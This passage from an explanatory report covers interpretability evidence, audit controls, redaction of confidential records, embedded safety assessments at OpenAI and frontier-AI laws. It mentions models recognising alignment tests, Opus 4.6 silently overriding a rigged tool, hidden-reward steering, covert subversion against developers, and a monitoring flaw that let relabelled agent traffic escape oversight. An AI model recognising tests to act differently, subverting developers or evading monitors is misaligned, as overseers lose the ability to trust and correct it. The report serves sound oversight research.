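Even if every measurement is correct, the results may fit more than one explanation. Lan and colleagues cite two conflicting studies that illustrate this. Both examined tiny networks with one hidden layer. The input is two permutations, or reorderings, of a few items, and the output is the permutation that results from applying one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same design and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put a given item in a given place. In their account, different neurons rule out different sets until one answer remains.

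Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. For example, the network's output scores correlate with a quantity computed from the matrices, but counting shared cosets would produce a similar correlation. Stander and colleagues supported their coset account with causal tests. When they swapped the parts of the network that process the first and second permutations, accuracy fell from over 99% to 1%, as they had expected.

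Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both studies had missed. The matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, which explains both the matrix patterns and the cosets. To compare the accounts, they tried to use each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network faster than they could by testing every input. Their account yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while the coset account yielded no useful guarantee for any.

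Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half the networks. They also repeated the earlier causal tests on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results still favored that account. In this case, passing a causal test was much weaker evidence for an explanation than the strong evidence against it that a failure would have provided.

Lan and colleagues attribute the confusion to inconsistent methods. But Stander and colleagues had recreated the earlier setup exactly, so a fuller record of it would probably not have settled the dispute. Closer study of the weights and a stricter test of each account did help.

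### When several circuits fit

Sometimes the evidence cannot single out one explanation, which researchers then call non-identifiable. For example, the function "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, and a network with spare neurons could contain circuits for both.

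In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several valid explanations in every case. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. In Mahale's search of GPT-2, circuits of equal size often led to different claims, which suggests that larger networks have a similar problem.

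A developer who disables one circuit and claims to have removed a dangerous behaviour may be wrong, because a rival circuit may still produce it. Rival circuits matter little if the claim is only about behaviour on the tested inputs, where they agree.

### How patching can change the answer

In activation patching, researchers often copy the activation of one component *k* from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, into the run of a corrupted prompt, which does not. The component's score is

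*score(k) = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run)*

where *F* is some measure of the behaviour. A high score suggests that the component contributes to it.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt names the Colosseum instead. A component that identifies the landmark will score highly, but one that detects that a city name should come next will score zero because it does the same thing in both runs. If the corrupted prompt were about a recipe, the second component could score highly too. A developer could therefore find a different circuit just by choosing a different corrupted prompt.

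The choice of *F* can also reverse the result. Here is an invented example in which the model has only three possible answers:

| Run | Paris logit | Rome logit | London logit | Paris minus Rome | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0.9% |
| Component A patched | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.7% |
| Component B patched | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6.3% |

Component A suppresses Rome, and component B promotes Paris. A matters more when measured by the difference in logits (a gain of 3 against 2), but B matters far more when measured by the probability of Paris (5.4 percentage points against 0.8).

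Lan and colleagues add that corrupted prompts can push activations outside their normal range and produce spurious scores. A record should therefore include results for several corrupted prompts and for both measures. A developer that claims to have found a circuit should also remove each component in turn to check that the circuit needs it.

### Controls that belong in the record

An outsider can judge a finding much better if the developer has tested rival explanations and stored the results. Lan and colleagues list several of the controls below as remedies for common errors. The examples apply the controls to the claim about Opus 4.6.

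| Control | Example | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | Repeat the procedure on a copy of Opus 4.6 with random weights | The verbalizer and grader find awareness in anything |
| Held-out inputs | Use an evaluation that nobody looked at while designing the grader | The grader works only on familiar benchmarks |
| Negative cases | Include real homework questions and risky but genuine coding sessions | The verbalizer responds to exam formats or danger |
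| Independent method | Train a linear probe on other evaluations and compare its verdicts | The result comes from the verbalizer's writing habits |
| Causal test | Steer the model, with random directions as a control, and measure its behaviour | The activations contain the information but do not affect behaviour |

Giving the judge a mismatched explanation is another useful null test. Lek and colleagues used the explanation of a closely related text with a different correct answer. If their judge had done equally well with it, the right explanation would have contained nothing specific to its text.

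A verbalizer might also only repeat nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizer could not have copied it from the model's replies, though it may have guessed it from the hints.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a rigged tool that returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and reused it. An independent method supported this account: an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output.

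Researchers ran a causal test on the odd-number task, in which a hidden reward led the model to give even numbers. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and turned the difference into a steering direction. Steering with it made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but note that the model may have responded as it would to a new instruction, so the test doesn't show that the activation was a belief.

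They also argue that independent checks are least available where auditors need them most. Researchers can confirm a hidden objective that they planted themselves, but with a commercial model they have no known answer to check against. Controls can then rule out particular rival explanations, but they don't establish that the remaining one is true.

### Continuous review and the danger of checklists

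Support for a finding can weaken after the developer files the record. Anthropic published its autoencoder research in May 2026, and by October the studies by Dingeto, Lek and colleagues, and Denamganaï had given auditors new reasons to doubt individual explanations.

Lan and colleagues call for continuous community review to supplement peer review. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and small corrections on a shared platform, where others could comment at any time. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, one researcher reported in a forum comment that they had retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit and recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

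The platform would also trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and alert people when any of these failed. If a later study discredited a version of a verbalizer, an auditor could look up every finding that relied on it, provided the records named the version.

The proposal has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers get little credit for checking others' work. A developer is also unlikely to post confidential activations. Public reviewers could test the method on open models, but they could not review the Opus 4.6 record.

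Lan and colleagues hope the discussions will lead to written guidelines, but they warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". The coset account would have passed a checklist item that asked only for a causal test. A developer could tick "held-out inputs" after testing more questions from the same benchmark, all with the same telltale format. For each control, the record should include the inputs, the numerical result and the rival explanation the control was meant to exclude, so an auditor can judge how hard the test was to pass.

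## Confidential evidence and the terms of disclosure

A developer with a complete record of the Opus 4.6 measurement, including the controls, still has to decide who may see it. Some reasons for withholding parts of the record are sound, while others mainly protect the developer's reputation.

### What a record gives away

Activations can reveal the text that produced them. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so someone with the weights and the activations for every token in a transcript can recover the text one token at a time. They try each token in the vocabulary in the first position, keep the one whose activation matches, and repeat the process for each later position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes at most 100,000 short calculations per position. Rounding the activations slightly would probably not prevent this, because the right token only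 has to match better than the wrong ones.

A file of 50 scattered activations is much safer. In the 6,212-token sample transcript, the recorded positions would be about 120 tokens apart, too many to recover by trying every combination. But anyone with the verbalizer can still use the file to generate explanations, which convey the text's theme and sometimes quote it. A developer who withholds a private conversation therefore has to withhold the verbalizer's explanations of it too.

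An auditor without the weights can't use the trial method or the verbalizer, but could train a decoder. A record with the tokens and activations of 200 test transcripts supplies 10,000 matched examples. A decoder trained on them might extract some information from the comparison group's activations, whose text the developer withheld. Ten thousand examples is not many, so the risk from one record is probably modest, but the risk grows with each additional release.

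The record also reveals details of the model's architecture. The length of an activation vector gives the model's width, and "layer 40 of 60" gives its depth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues publish only an approximate depth, which is enough to judge the finding but not to replay it.

Publishing the test prompts can make the test less valid. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that a model may do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the answers, and recommends private or new tasks where possible. The problem is worse for a study of evaluation awareness, because a later model trained on the destructive-coding prompts is more likely to recognise them as a test.

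*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds a legal worry, that a court may compel disclosure of documents a developer has shared, and a reputational one, that outsiders may uncover improprieties. The legal risk calls for careful handling of the files, but the chance of exposing improprieties is no reason to keep a finding from the public.

### Three tiers for one record

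Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public reporting: nothing, a statement that an assessment took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning. They warn that a bare statement can create a false sense of security, because readers may take a developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. They recommend detailed reports at least quarterly.

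Even a detailed public report can't include most of an interpretability record. The developer could divide the record behind the rewritten claim about Opus 4.6 like this:

| Tier | Contents | What its readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Claim and definitions, all grades without the text, grader's prompt, results of the controls, list of redactions, Merkle root of the full record | The arithmetic and the wording of the claim |
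| Restricted record, for named auditors under a confidentiality agreement | Token IDs, explanations, activations at the 50 positions, exact layer, run settings | The grades, the exclusions, the scores of any linear probe |
| Access on site or through an enclave | The model, the verbalizer, the capture software, the logs of all runs | The source of the activations, runs that the developer left out, new experiments |

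The Merkle root connects the tiers, because an auditor who receives the restricted record can check it against the root in the public report.

On-site access can expose faults that no file would contain. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one flaw METR found was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and hid it from monitoring. A similar fault in software that captures transcripts could drop whole classes of them from a record, and every file in that record would still look complete.

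### How to mark a redaction

METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, written with Redwood Research, explains how significant the redactions are. Its broader *Frontier Risk Report*, as Charnock and colleagues note, acknowledges that some supporting context is missing but does not mark each omission, so readers can't tell which conclusions the omissions affect.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to have only a narrow right to redact. They cite a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that would let a developer remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The "commercially sensitive" category is too broad, since almost any bad safety result could drive customers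 away.

For an interpretability finding, each redaction should carry a mark that specifies what is missing, who removed it, why, and which conclusion it weakens. These entries are invented:

| Removed | By | Reason | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact layer number | Developer | Architecture | None on the rates, but nobody can replay the record without it |
| Explanations for two flagged comparison transcripts | Developer | Users' private code | None against the claim, because the gap would widen if these flags were false alarms |
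| Explanations for six flagged test transcripts | Developer | They mention an unreleased product | The gap could be 9 points instead of 12 |
| Two test prompts | Auditor | Needed for future tests | None on the rates, but readers can't judge how artificial these prompts are |

An auditor can fill in the last column by assuming that every withheld item counts against the claim. Suppose the procedure flags 32 of 200 test transcripts and 8 of 200 comparison transcripts, a gap of 12 percentage points. If nobody outside the company can inspect 6 of the 32, the worst case is that all 6 are false alarms. That leaves 26, or 13%, and a gap of 9 points, still above the 5-point margin in the rewritten claim.

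With 15 flagged test transcripts withheld, the worst-case gap falls to 4.5 points, and the claim depends on the developer's word. Withholding 15 unflagged comparison transcripts has the same effect, because each might contain awareness that the grader missed. The developer can therefore withhold up to 14 such items without the redactions becoming material. Withheld items that a trusted auditor has read don't count toward this limit, so the mark should also record who saw them before they were removed.

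Redacting part of a result can change the impression it gives. OpenAI's playbook describes a test in which the safety lab Apollo Research indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment or lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the counterfactual versions. If OpenAI had redacted the reasoning, readers would have seen only the reassuring part of the result, that the model answered correctly.

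The same playbook lists what a third-party report should contain: the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the validity checks. The whole list is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook does not call for evaluators to mark what they omit for those reasons.

### Four organisations inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named its first four assessors. Their terms differ, according to OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, and to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

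| Organisation | Subject | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | At first, selected models and training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
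| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from that run's checkpoints, records of training and test episodes, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Its work follows a format that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended in September, in which assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. It will assess four claims:

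- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers.
- Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

METR sets its own priorities within the one run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors a second time.

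Goodfire is an interpretability company, so its assessment is the closest of the four to the findings this report covers. It also comes with the fewest promises to outsiders. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the results to make safety improvements, and that Goodfire will publish findings as the collaboration progresses. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help with interpretability but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A published finding from Goodfire would leave an outside reader in the same position as the Opus 4.6 finding does, unless a record came with it.

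### Redactions, attestations and the right to explain

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. The paper calls this right to describe its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

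Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

This rule matters for interpretability because the files don't show every analysis a team tried. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that colleagues built 20 probes and reported the one with the best result. That would change how an auditor reads the probe's score, yet Apollo could publish the remark only with OpenAI's attestation or after finding traces of the other 19. The rule protects against rumour and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence most likely to expose selective reporting. The right to report a refusal only partly makes up for that, since readers would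 learn that something is missing but not what.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but some of its terms are tighter. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an assessor sees on site. Transluce can say publicly whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. The complete report, including what is withheld from the public, goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

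Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Readers can then see what evidence the assessor requested but never received, which a list of deletions from the finished report would not show.

Assessors may also have to wait before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. The delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could exploit. But evaluation awareness has no quick fix, and if the developer retrained the model during the delay, the published result would describe a model that no longer exists. The assessor should therefore record the checkpoint and seal the record before the waiting period begins.

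The four organisations' independence also depends on money. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace. Anthropic and Accenture, by contrast, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This may conflict with the conditions of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for such work. Charnock and colleagues report that under these conditions evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

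### The dispute over Apollo's access

Critics objected within days of OpenAI's announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

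OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Apollo joined the disagreement in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in a public post that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.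 Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI's announcement had promised and too little to assess the claims. As of 5 December the two sides were still negotiating.

Chen's phrase "initial access" allows for more access later, so both accounts could be partly right. But if the scope stays as Meinke describes it, Apollo could assess very little of what it set out to assess. Three of the four claims are that something did not happen or does not occur, so how well they can be supported depends on how much of the relevant activity the assessor samples. One part of one model's training is evidence about incentives in that part, but it includes no internal use, so it can't support the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

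The public at least knows about the disagreement while there is still time to widen access. Without a right to discuss its conditions, Apollo might have had to choose between staying silent and leaving.

### What the law requires

OpenAI opened its doors voluntarily. The laws on frontier models, as they stood in December 2026, require much less access:

| Law | What the developer must do | Outside checks |
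|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators test their models |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | No audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No audit |
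| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a framework that covers the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks | Annual independent audit of compliance, from 2028 |

None of these duties is specifically about interpretability records, and no outside evaluator is known to have received activations under the EU code. The European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself since August 2026 and might obtain internal records that way, but independent auditors do not have this power.

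A developer can obey all four laws and still make claims that no outsider can check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish legal sufficiency from verification feasibility. Legal sufficiency is whether a developer's documents satisfy the text of the law, and the developer's own signed statement may be enough. Verification feasibility is whether an independent party could check the underlying claim with the access it can get.

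Their example from the EU AI Act is a rule that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. The Act doesn't specify a method or how faithful the interpretation has to be. Under a permissive reading, a picture highlighting the words a model attended to would satisfy the rule, as would a verbalizer's explanation, even if it misrepresented the computation.

Seth and Sankarapu rate each law by comparing the access its evidence requires with the access independent verifiers routinely have. They judge that secure access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55. They rate SB 53 worse, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would take access that verifiers do not have at any scale. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic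 risk without that requirement.

The ratings are based on the voluntary access given in 2024 and 2025. Apollo's and METR's access to training checkpoints goes further, but Seth and Sankarapu exclude one-off arrangements, so the November pilots would change the ratings only if such access became routine. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to voluntary access agreements: linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Probes would be the easiest to add, because patching requires the running model and a before-and-after comparison requires records from two checkpoints.

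Starting in 2028, the Illinois audits will test the difference between the two questions. Suppose a developer's framework promises a check for unspoken evaluation awareness before every release. An auditor could confirm compliance from a dated report of the check. The auditor would need the explanations and grades to confirm the rate in that report, and help from someone with the weights to confirm where the activations came from.
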